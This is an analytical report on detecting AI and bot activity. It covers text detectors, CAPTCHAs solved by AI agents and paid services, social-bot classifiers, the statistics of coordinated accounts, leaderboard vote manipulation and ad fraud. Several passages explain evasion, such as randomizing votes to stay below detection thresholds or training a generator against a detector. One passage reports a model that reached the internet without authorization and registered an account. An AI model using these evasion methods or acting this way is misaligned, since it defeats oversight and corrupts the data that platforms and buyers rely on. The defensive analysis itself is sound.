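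The winning detector's one serious weakness was a kind of heavily paraphrased text, 42% of which it missed. The paraphrasing often produced long runs of repeated punctuation or what looked like random words, so these misses are less worrying than the rate suggests. Most detectors still judged writing to be human when its author had tried to hide their own style. They had more trouble recognizing an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty as human writing.

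Even so, if 1% of texts were AI-generated, only about 62% of the winner's flags would be correct.

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) promised to test detectors on new models and disguises that their builders would not know about in advance. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, came second with a mean score of 0.974 and credits careful selection of training data. The 2025 winner scored 0.989, but on a different test set, so the lower score isn't evidence of a decline. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that when a team moved its detector to new kinds of text in a related task, measures of vocabulary and of how well a text compresses still worked. Clues specific to one generator, which had worked very well in training, never appeared in the new texts. A detector built around clues specific to today's most popular chatbot may therefore need replacing when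 people switch to another one.

### What carries over to scores

None of these percentages apply to bounded responses such as ratings. A single rating has almost none of the many features that a generator has to get right in a 500-word text. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained an AI rater against a detector of judgments, so it isn't known whether the rater's ability to evade detection would transfer to unseen detectors any better than the text generators' did.

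The theory carries over because it covers any kind of item. A detector's limited capacity matters much less for short sets of scores, since a computer can easily tabulate all 3,125 combinations of five ratings. If a generator passes a test on these combinations with a large enough sample, its score frequencies are close to human ones. As in the previous section, the number of ratings limits detection here, rather than the detector's size or computing power. Size and computing power matter again when the detector has to consider what each rating was for, or an account's whole history. A hundred five-point ratings can form about 10⁷⁰ sequences, far too many to tabulate.

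A labeling company has two advantages over the detector builders in the contest. It can pool a worker's ratings, while the contest requires builders to judge each text in isolation. It also controls which items a worker receives, so it can change the test without announcing it.

The generator's main advantage is that it can imitate human ratings without making the model's opinions any worse. A program can convert those opinions into ratings that match how often people give each score, as Guo did. Disguising an essay is harder, because every change risks damaging the writing.

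An AI rater that truly matches people also does less harm to the data. On a five-point scale, replacing human ratings with AI ratings at a total variation distance of 0.02 from them can change the average by at most 0.08 points, or 0.008 points if only 10% of the ratings are AI-generated. Passing one particular detector does not guarantee this, because the real distance may be much larger than that detector can measure.

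Someone who wants to change a result can't imitate people perfectly, because their votes must differ from people's votes to change it. If people prefer model A half of the time and a manipulator's account votes for it 60% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between the account's behavior and people's is at least 0.10, however well the generator imitates people in other ways. But it would take about 590 votes from that account to guarantee that the false positive and false negative rates add up to 5% or less, and a manipulator can spread the votes over many accounts. Some honest visitors also prefer model A, so favoring it doesn't prove that an account is manipulating the result.

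## CAPTCHAs: the record of tests that machines should fail

A manipulator who spreads votes over many accounts has to create those accounts first, and websites have long used CAPTCHAs to make this harder. A CAPTCHA is a small task that a visitor must complete before registering or posting, such as typing distorted letters or clicking every picture of a traffic light. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

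The detectors described so far look for differences between what people and AI systems produce. A CAPTCHA instead sets a task that people can do and programs supposedly can't. Websites have used CAPTCHAs for more than 20 years against attackers with a financial incentive to beat them, so there is a long record of how well such tests work over time.

### The original bargain

In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA by two conditions. Most people must be able to pass the test, and it must be possible to turn any program that passes more than a certain share of the time into a solution to a hard AI problem. A CAPTCHA therefore either keeps bots off a website or, if someone breaks it, advances AI research.

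A CAPTCHA can stop working without any flaw in its design, because it relies on an AI problem that is hard only at a particular time. Von Ahn and colleagues call an AI problem hard if no existing program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is difficult, and both conditions can change as the field advances.

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs failed in this way. In 2014, Goodfellow and other researchers at Google reported that a neural network built to read house numbers in street photographs could also read the hardest category of distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. The bargain worked in reverse, because progress in AI broke the test instead of coming from efforts to break it. In the *HLL* benchmark (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), five leading models transcribed distorted text correctly 98% to 100% of the time.

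*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more modest, economic premise, that the task only has to take a person little effort and be expensive to do with software. A test can meet this standard even after programs have learned to pass it, as long as passing costs more than the attacker stands to gain.

### From distorted text to risk scores

Websites first replaced distorted text with pictures. In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, a visitor ticks a box and may then have to pick out the squares that show a bus or a crosswalk. By 2023 this was no longer much of an obstacle to software. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their performance with published results for bots. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50% to 84% right, while the best bot took less than a second and got 99.8%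 right. On reCAPTCHA's picture grids, people got 81% right and bots got 85%. The comparison is rough because the bots' figures came from other papers, some of which used older versions of the tests. Even so, making text harder to read was clearly hindering people more than programs.

A second study that year, *Dazed & Confused*, followed more than 3,600 real users of reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months. The researchers estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on the system worldwide and thought it provided very little security.

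Risk scores have since replaced many of the puzzles. reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing and uses signals from the browser and the visitor's behavior to give the session a score between 0.0 and 1.0. The website decides what to do with low scores, and the default threshold is 0.5. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: puzzles drive customers away, and they check only a single moment, while background signals cover the whole visit. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found at least one on 35,786 of them. About two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3.

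A risk score depends heavily on the visitor's past. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer report that users with a browsing history faced a median of 2 challenges, and users without one faced 5. They also built a program that solved all the picture challenges it met, so the pictures did much less than browsing history to separate people from programs.

This is hard on people who have a new computer or delete their cookies for privacy. They resemble bots in the features the system measures, much like the students in Garland's analysis whose natural style is close to an AI's. The shift also dropped the "public" requirement in the CAPTCHA name. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a CAPTCHA's code and data to be open, so that only the difficulty of the problem kept programs out. A risk score depends partly on keeping its signals secret, so outsiders can't easily check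 how often it turns people away.

### Paying somebody else to pass

Paying a person to solve a CAPTCHA is much simpler than breaking it with an advance in AI, which von Ahn's bargain assumes is the only way. Commercial services have offered this for years. The customer's program forwards each challenge, the service returns the solution, and the program carries on.

In older measurements collected by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *COGNITION*, CAPTCHA-solving services were 80% to 90% accurate on the first try and charged 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge. The services now mix human workers with AI, and prices have fallen. The seven that Ousat and colleagues tested in 2026 charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand challenges, and the largest has about 1.2 million users a month. The seven services passed every kind of visible challenge in the tests 100% of the time. Against reCAPTCHA v3, which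 usually has no puzzle to forward, they succeeded only 23% of the time on average.

When a paid worker solves a CAPTCHA, the test correctly identifies the solver as human, but that person has nothing to do with the account that is about to post.

hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that its challenges are still effective because they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. This is plausible for spam, where each message earns a tiny fraction of a cent. It is much less convincing for a leaderboard. Suppose that a leaderboard required a visible challenge for every vote. At the listed prices, the challenges for 1,000 votes, which is the minimum for a new model to appear on Arena, would cost at most $5. An AI company would hardly notice.

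### What AI models can solve in 2026

People who don't want to use a solving service can now have AI models do much of the solving. For *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 interactive puzzles of 20 types and tested several systems on 4,000 of them. An agent had to look at screenshots, click or drag in the right place, and in most cases press a submit button.

| Solver | Puzzles solved on the first try |
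|---|---|
| Untrained open model (Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters) | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.2% |
| The same 9-billion-parameter model after training | 71.7% |
| People (two annotators) | 94.1% |

As a detector, an average puzzle catches about 28% of the trained model's attempts and wrongly rejects about 6% of people. An earlier stage of the trained model solved 86% of the puzzles when given five tries at each.

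Nearly all of the improvement came from showing the model 12,000 worked solutions. Reinforcement learning, with the website's own verdict as the reward, added only 1.2 percentage points. The untrained model failed mainly because it pressed submit in only about a fifth of its attempts, so its 11.4% score is a poor measure of whether it could see the answers. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) also reports that a small trained model outperformed the best closed model it was compared with, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

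Training helped much less on unfamiliar puzzles. The trained model solved 51% and 20% of the puzzles on two outside benchmarks. A website can therefore still gain some time by changing its puzzles, though probably not much. Wang and colleagues had identified six puzzle types that the models of 2025 could hardly solve, and *CaptchaArena* includes new puzzles of the same types.

| Puzzle type | GPT-5 with two worked examples | Best system in *CaptchaArena* | People in *CaptchaArena* |
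|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an object to match a direction | 50% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Click icons in a given order | 25% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Place a dot at the end of a path | 0% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Click the largest area | 0% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Add up the dice | 0% | 22.5% | 83.0% |
| Select every patch showing an object | 0% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

The two studies used different interfaces, and Wang and colleagues had only about 20 puzzles of each type, so the change is approximate. Even so, three of the six types are close to broken. The two types that resist machines best are also the hardest for people. A website that relied on patch selection would turn away more than a quarter of people on their first attempt.

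Wang and colleagues also showed that a redesign can work, at least for a while. In one puzzle, the solver picks out an animal. Leading models solved it more than 95% of the time, but their success rate fell to 0% when the researchers added exact placement and counting. However, exact placement is one of the skills at which later systems improved most.

CAPTCHAs are harder for today's models when they also check how the visitor solves the puzzle. Song and colleagues ran eight puzzle types in two versions, one that checked only the answer and one that also required plausible clicks and drags. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% on the first version and 23.8% on the second, where the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45.0%. The rules were written for a simulation, and a real website would also need to know how often they reject people. The agents in *CaptchaArena* could not imitate human mouse movements,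 so a site that checks mouse movements would probably stop more than 28% of attempts.

Still, a program can learn to imitate human movement. Ousat and colleagues cite earlier research in which a program trained for months on the scores that reCAPTCHA v3 gave it, until it evaded detection up to 99.6% of the time. That program is an example of the fourth level of opponent, a generator trained against the detector. CAPTCHAs are unusually exposed to this kind of training because every visitor has to find out right away whether they passed, while a company that checks ratings can delay revealing its results.

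Anecdotal evidence from September 2026 is mixed. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes an Anthropic safety report about a test in which the company's model Mythos 5 reached the open internet without authorization and tried to register an account on a software site, where a CAPTCHA held it up. According to a description quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired. Anthropic (2026) makes clear that the model eventually registered an account, so the CAPTCHA only delayed it.

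Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a game made of absurdly difficult CAPTCHAs. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," he writes. Both stories could easily be true, because one strong model's failure is a poor guide to what another can do. On the puzzles in *CaptchaArena* that involve spotting unusual images, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.5%.

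### Detecting agents without a puzzle

If models can solve most puzzles, a website might do better to look for signs that an AI agent is operating the browser. Several companies sell systems that do this, and most of the published tests come from those companies.

*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test by Resemble AI in which six existing tools missed at least 85% of the agents, while the company's own product, RAD-S1, caught at least 98.8%. Resemble AI has an interest in this result, and it did not report how many sessions it tested or what share of people RAD-S1 wrongly flags. Without that false-positive rate, the 98.8% means very little. If RAD-S1 flagged 5% of people and 1% of sessions were agents, only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

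Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* gives more detail about its methods. The company's founders tested five detection systems on 150 automated sessions each, with tasks that included an online survey and a product review with a star rating. The systems detected between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's own system detected the most. Only a third of the sessions used AI agents. Another third used simple scripts, so a system could score 33% by catching every script and nothing else. The founders acknowledge that they didn't measure false positives and that nobody tuned the agents to evade detection.

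According to their notes, they counted a session as caught if hCaptcha showed a challenge and the agent didn't complete it. Many agents refused to try, but most of those that did try solved the challenge easily. Part of hCaptcha's score therefore comes from agents refusing to try, and a dishonest user would want an agent that doesn't refuse.

Ousat and colleagues, university researchers who don't sell a detector, tested eight AI agents and found that whether reCAPTCHA accepted an agent depended strongly on its browser and Google account. An agent could fail in one browser and pass in another with no change to its model. Cloudflare's Turnstile was more sensitive to how the agent controlled the browser. The results of such tests therefore depend partly on which browsers the testers chose, which may help explain why the vendors' tests disagree so much about the same products. Roundtable's *Proof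 of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* asserts that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers, yet the company's benchmark ranks reCAPTCHA v3, together with hCaptcha, just behind Roundtable's own product.

An agent can also look trustworthy without anyone trying to deceive, because a user who lets an AI assistant work in her everyday browser gives it an established account and years of history.

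### Why a rating can't work as a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA needs an answer key, such as a record of which squares contain a bus, so that the website can fail visitors who pick the wrong ones. Ratings can't be checked this way because there is no correct rating that only a person could supply. One reviewer may sincerely give a paper a 3 and another a 6, and an AI system can give either score.

The closest equivalent to a CAPTCHA is the set of psychological questions that Dgani and colleagues used, which people and AI systems answer differently by default. To pass, a program only has to know how people usually answer, which anyone can find out by running a survey. Von Ahn's CAPTCHAs were meant to be harder to pass because a program would have to solve a hard AI problem.

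So the challenge has to be separate from the rating, like the attention checks that researchers put in surveys. It then tests the session, and the result can be wrong about the judgment in both directions:

| Who gives the rating | Likely result of the challenge | Is the judgment a person's own? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who answers honestly | Pass | Yes |
| An honest person with a new browser, or who fails a hard puzzle | Extra challenges or a block | Yes |
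| A person who solves the puzzle and copies a chatbot's rating | Pass | No |
| An agent that uses a solving service | Pass, if the challenge is visible | No |
| An agent in its owner's everyday browser | Often a pass, if the check is a risk score | No |

Roundtable points out that bots type at an unnaturally even pace and never go back to correct themselves. Tracking such behavior doesn't solve the problem of copied ratings, because a worker who reads a chatbot's verdict in another window and clicks the same answer still moves the mouse like any other person. The protocol that Cloudflare and several browser makers are developing to replace CAPTCHAs, described in TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026), would not reveal what is in the other window either.

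More frequent challenges would mostly burden honest workers. In the study by Searles and colleagues, people took 15 to 26 seconds to solve a picture grid. At that rate, a labeler who had to solve one before each of 180 comparisons would spend 45 to 78 minutes on puzzles. A labeler who copies a chatbot's answers would spend as long on the puzzles but still save time on the comparisons, so the challenges would give honest workers another reason to use a chatbot.

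CAPTCHAs are therefore most useful where visitors are anonymous and the main threat is a large number of fake votes, as on a leaderboard. They can make casting thousands of those votes slower and slightly more expensive. They are of little use to a conference, which already knows who its reviewers are. The problem there is that a real reviewer, logged in to her own account, may have asked a chatbot to evaluate the paper.

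## Social bots: the record of judging accounts by their behavior

A CAPTCHA tests a visitor once, but a website can watch what an account does over months or years. Researchers have studied this approach most closely on Twitter (now X), where they look for social bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. Some social bots openly share news or disaster warnings. Others pose as people to promote a product or a politician, and detecting them is much like detecting an AI rater that poses as human.

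### How an account classifier works

The best-known detector is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. It uses more than 1,000 features of an account (Davis, Varol and colleagues, *BotOrNot*, 2016). These describe the account's profile (such as number of followers), timing (such as gaps between tweets), content (such as variety of vocabulary) and network of contacts. A random forest, the type of classifier J-Detector also uses, computes a bot score from these features, equal to the share of its decision trees that classify the account as a bot.

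*Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) explains that a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the account is a bot, partly because most accounts are human. Many users had misread the score this way, so version 3 added a probability, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that 15% of accounts are bots. On that assumption, an account whose score is five times as common among bots as among people has only about a 47% chance of being a bot.

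Version 4 has one classifier for people and a separate one for each kind of bot, because human accounts resemble each other more than different kinds of bots do. Adjective frequency helps identify old-fashioned spam bots, which advertise products. It is less useful for identifying fake followers, which customers buy to look popular, but such accounts tend to follow far more accounts than follow them.

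### Bots that people took for people

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves of bots. Until about 2011, most had sparse profiles, few followers and obvious signs of automation. The next wave had detailed profiles and more followers, but they often followed each other, which exposed them as a group. From 2016, researchers reported a third wave of bots with stolen photos, thousands of real followers and only an occasional malicious post among many harmless ones. A classifier built for the second wave failed on the third.

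*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied three groups of these newer bots. In one, a marketing firm ran almost 1,000 accounts for a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts mostly posted quotes and songs, but whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each group.

People also missed most of the newer bots. The researchers paid 247 Twitter users to label accounts as genuine or automated, with at least three people judging each account. The majority verdict was correct for 92% of genuine accounts and 91% of older bots, but for only 24% of the newer ones. The table shows how many of the newer bots each automated method caught.

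| Method | What it examines | Rome campaign bots caught | Amazon product spammers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own measures | Not public | 9% | 0.4% |
| BotOrNot | One account at a time | 21% | 95% |
| Classifier for second-wave bots | One account at a time | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering, mostly by tweet text | Groups | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | Groups | 94% | 94% |
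| "Digital DNA" | Groups | 97% | 86% |

The digital DNA method encodes each account's actions as a string of letters, then searches for accounts that share a suspiciously long stretch. It wrongly flagged 2% of human accounts as bots in the Rome test and none in the Amazon test. Cresci and colleagues invented this method and had confirmed which accounts were bots by comparing accounts with each other, so the test favored methods that do the same. Even so, BotOrNot's results show how much the performance of a detector that judges accounts individually depends on the kind of bot.

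Cresci classified 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that 2018 was the first year in which new detectors that examine groups of accounts outnumbered those that examine single accounts. He also notes that researchers usually built a new detector only after finding bots that the old ones missed, so each new kind of bot operated freely for a long time.

### Botometer and its critics

*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. The accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many openly declared bots, so most should have been easy to classify. Botometer's AUROC was a respectable 0.85. But when the data were reweighted so that 15% of accounts were bots, and a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study was applied, only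 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. With German politicians as the human accounts, 76% of the flags were wrong.

The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots, 7% of the German politicians, and only 0.6% of the US politicians were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A study that used scores from a single day could have produced a different result a week later.

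Botometer's developers replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above the threshold and found only one whose account was, because it automatically posted the politician's Facebook posts to Twitter. They accept that version 4 performs better than the version 3 they tested. Yang and colleagues themselves advise against treating every account above some threshold as a bot, and suggest comparing the scores of whole groups. But comparing groups only partly solves the problem, because different groups of real people can also have quite different scores.

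Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none. Their disagreement with Botometer's developers is partly about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil take a social bot to be an automated account with a malicious operator who wants to manipulate public opinion, while the developers count any account that is even partly automated. Peer reviews that a chatbot has polished raise the same problem of definition.

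The most damaging criticism concerns the data. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 11 widely used collections of labeled accounts. On most of them, a decision tree with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions did nearly as well as the best published model. On the dataset from the 2017 study, a single question was 98% accurate. One question that worked was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters.

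They then trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out a different dataset each time. For six of the ten, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots and the share of people labeled correctly) was between 0.52 and 0.57. Guessing would score 0.5. Most of the better results were on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

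Developers of Botometer and of several datasets answered both papers in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They consider it unfair to compare a general detector with a tiny classifier trained for one dataset. They also object that the critics faulted the whole field after testing only detectors trained on labeled accounts, a type already well known to have trouble with new kinds of bots. They add that Gallwitz and Kreil labeled accounts human even when those accounts posted news headlines automatically.

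The reply is right that these results provide little evidence about methods that compare accounts with each other. But it doesn't show that the high accuracy figures on the benchmarks are reliable, and it concedes the main point, that detectors trained on labeled accounts often fail on new ones. Detectors of AI ratings could easily have the same flaw. If the human ratings in a dataset come from one source and the AI ratings from a single prompt, a detector may learn to recognize how the researchers collected the data.

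### Accounts that are too similar

Accounts that each look human may still resemble each other too closely. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to find them. The method starts with a behavior that independent people would rarely share, such as posting the same images or retweeting the same messages. It links accounts that share this behavior unusually often, giving less weight to very popular items, and then looks for clusters. In one case, 23 accounts used the same username within five days, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

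The same idea applies to ratings. Suppose 1,000 accounts each judge the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers, and people are evenly split on every pair. One operator controls 20 of the accounts and has them all pick the same preselected winner for each pair. A person is equally likely to produce any sequence of 100 choices, so a detector that examines a single account can't tell whether the operator controls it unless it has the operator's choices. But accounts run by two different people agree on about 50 of the pairs, give or take 5, while the operator's accounts agree on all 100.

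Now suppose that each account answers a share *r* of the pairs at random. Two of the operator's accounts both follow the plan on (1 − *r*)² of the pairs and agree half of the time on the rest, so

expected agreement = ½ + ½(1 − *r*)².

In the table, the signal is the extra agreement between two of these accounts, divided by the normal variation of 5 percentage points.

| Answers given at random | Agreement | Signal | Extra votes for the operator's choices, per account | Accounts needed for the same total effect |
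|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 2.5 | 25 | 40 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.4 | 10 | 100 |

Random answers weaken the signal faster than they weaken the operator's influence. When half of the answers are random, each account's influence falls by half and the signal falls by three quarters. Almost 3,000 pairs of honest accounts would agree on at least 63 of the 100 comparisons by luck, so that much agreement between two accounts isn't suspicious. It is still suspicious when twenty accounts all agree that much with each other.

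*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) calculates when such a group becomes impossible to detect. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, no method is reliable if the signal is below about √(2 ln(*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1)). A search through every possible group succeeds if the signal is above about 2√(ln(*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1)). For 20 accounts among 1,000, these thresholds are about 0.64 and 0.91, so the operator can hide the group by answering 80% of the pairs at random.

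However, the operator would then need 100 accounts to have the same total effect. For a group of 100, the search succeeds above about 0.31, so the signal of 0.4 is detectable again. Randomness therefore hides the group mainly by making it less influential. (Nobody can really search every group, as there are about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 accounts from 1,000, and faster methods may need a stronger signal.)

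Coordination is much easier to detect when a labeling company knows which accounts to compare. If it notices that 20 workers share a payment account, it can calculate their average agreement over all 190 pairs. Honest workers would average 50%, give or take 0.4 percentage points, so even an average of 52% would be strong evidence of coordination. Iannucci and colleagues show that combining *M* independent and equally strong signals, such as choices and timing, lowers every threshold by a factor of √*M*.

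### How much similarity is normal?

Real people agree more when one answer is clearly better, and their behavior also becomes more similar as they become more active. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026), the typical similarity expected by chance between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten recorded actions to above 0.9 at 500. A fixed limit on similarity would therefore flag the most active honest users.

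Iannucci and colleagues tested their theory on 26 known influence campaigns, using seven kinds of behavior, such as sharing links and replying to posts. They tried four definitions of chance, including one that assumes people act at random times, one that allows for each account's daily routine, and one that allows for many people reacting to a popular post at once. For most kinds of behavior, the choice of definition changed whether coordination was easy, hard or impossible to detect under the theory. Their algorithms also nearly always found a group of accounts that behaved significantly more alike than chance would predict, even when that group wasn't the campaign. Finding a tight cluster is therefore weak evidence of a campaign by itself.

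A cluster doesn't show that the accounts are automated, either. Pacheco and colleagues found people and likely bots working together in the same campaigns. With ratings, a cluster can also form without coordination, because workers who have never met may agree too closely if they all copy the same chatbot. Two runs of the same Claude model agreed too closely in Guo's experiment. The method is therefore useful for provenance detection, since it can expose copied ratings even when workers haven't conspired, but the company should not accuse those workers of working together.

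### Language-model accounts and AI swarms

Language models can give every account its own personality and wording, which removes the repeated text that exposed many older bots. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), there is evidence that such agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without a person directing them.

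A 2025 case showed how easily AI accounts can go unnoticed. Researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts for several months on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities, and the researchers reported in a draft paper that no user had raised concerns that AI wrote them. Because the users weren't looking for AI, the case is weak evidence of what a detector could have done.

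Existing detectors do worse on the simulated AI accounts described in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), which have realistic networks of contacts. Detectors that analyze such networks had F1 scores of 60% to 70% on these accounts, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of bots in the data. Orenstein (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, reports attacks that cut the accuracy of LLM-based detectors by up to 48%, and a defense combining several LLMs that stayed 86% accurate. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a detector that called every account human would be 85% accurate if 15% of accounts were bots.

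*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that manipulation by coordinated AI agents is fundamentally difficult to detect, partly because each agent is indistinguishable from a person. Individual agents may be indistinguishable, but a group with a common goal still has to push in the same direction. As in the example with 20 accounts, the agents can hide this by acting more independently, but then they need more accounts or have less influence.

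Outsiders now have much less data for checking any of this on real accounts. Elon Musk had used Botometer's results to argue that Twitter had more bots than it admitted. The tool's creator publicly disputed that use, according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*. After Musk bought the company, it ended free access to its data in 2023, which halted many research projects on bots. Yang and colleagues hoped that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers data, would help, but they weren't sure it would work in practice. Simulations can partly fill the gap, although *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that people have already documented real botnets run by language models. An organization that collects ratings has an advantage over outsiders because it has its own records.

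### Manipulating a leaderboard

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how many votes it would take to change the rankings on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). In an offline simulation with no bot protection or similar defenses, roughly a thousand votes were enough to promote a chosen model or demote its competitors. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defenses that they estimate make an attack substantially more expensive. At the time, the developers were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA.

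*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied manipulation using more than 100,000 real votes from the site. Votes between two other models can also change a model's score, because they change the scores of its competitors, so a detector that examines only the votes involving a suspiciously successful model would miss some of the manipulation. The site hides which models wrote the answers until after the vote. A manipulator therefore also has to recognize the models, and anything that makes this harder is a defense.

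Logins are probably more useful than CAPTCHAs, which solving services bypass cheaply. A login links an account's votes, so the site can examine the account's history and limit how often it votes. But a manipulator can open many accounts, so some people propose requiring users to prove that each account belongs to a different person.

Accounts on a leaderboard are hard to compare because visitors write their own prompts, so two accounts almost never judge the same pair of answers. The site can still check whether they favor the same models, but if it had 100 models and showed every pairing equally often, two accounts with ten votes each would have a pair of models in common only about 2% of the time. It would have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as timing and network addresses. A labeling company can avoid this problem by giving many workers some of the same comparisons, though it then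 pays for the same judgment more than once.

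## Ad fraud: the record of filtering paid traffic

Online advertisers also pay for something only people can supply, in their case attention. They have been trying to filter out machines for longer than labeling companies have, and they lose money whenever a filter fails.

### How a fake view earns money

When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software typically offers the ad space in an automated auction that ends before the page has loaded. A supply-side platform sells the space for the publisher, and demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers. The winning advertiser pays for one impression, meaning one showing of its ad. Some advertisers pay for clicks instead.

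Anyone who owns a website, or can pretend to own one, can therefore make money by using programs to visit it. Each ad impression earns very little, so the fraud has to be done on a large scale, which software makes easy.

### Lists first, then behavior

The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure audiences, sets the industry's rules. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides the traffic that advertisers shouldn't pay for into two categories.

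**General invalid traffic** is invalid traffic that routine checks can find. Each visitor's browser sends an IP address and a "user agent", a line of text that names the software. Undisguised crawlers, such as those that index pages for search engines, can be identified by their user agent. A filter checks both the address and the user agent against industry lists of known bots and of data centers that no human traffic should come from.

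**Sophisticated invalid traffic** includes infected home computers, faked clicks and bots that imitate people. Detecting it requires statistical analysis of behavior and often a human investigator. The verification firm Integral Ad Science (IAS, 2025) combines rules for odd behavior, machine learning for patterns the rules don't cover, and a laboratory that reverse-engineers malware. Accredited companies must filter general invalid traffic, but for most of them filtering the sophisticated kind is optional.

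The Council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that may be impossible to prove. It classes both harmless crawlers and people paid to click on ads as invalid traffic. This is a sensible precedent for ratings, where a person who copies a chatbot's answers is human but doesn't provide what the buyer paid for.

The rules also allow a filter to leave some impressions unclassified. If a company receives enough information to classify only 85 of 100 impressions, it must report a "decision rate" of 85% and list the other 15 as unknown. A leaderboard could likewise list visitors who vote once as unknown.

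Filters can act before the auction ("pre-bid") or after the ad has appeared. The Council requires only the later check and discourages careless use of the earlier one, because a bot's operator can use the absence of ads to work out what gave the bot away. Google told AdExchanger's *Adalytics* that it sometimes shows ads to suspected bots, partly to avoid alerting their operators and partly to collect more evidence before deciding. Google can still mark the traffic as invalid before it bills the advertiser. Delayed verdicts are thus already normal in the ad industry, which has much more experience with cheats than AI labeling does.

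### Methbot and 3ve

Two large schemes got past these filters for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* describes Methbot, which Aleksandr Zhukov ran from September 2014 to December 2016. He rented more than 2,000 data center servers, programmed them to load real ads on blank pages, and told buyers that the pages belonged to *The New York Times* and about 6,000 other publishers.

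The bots scrolled, faked mouse movements, clicked a random number of times and stopped videos halfway through. They accepted cookies, got past CAPTCHAs and appeared to have Facebook accounts. To get around the lists of data centers, Zhukov leased more than 765,000 IP addresses and registered them in the names of major internet providers, so his servers looked like home computers.

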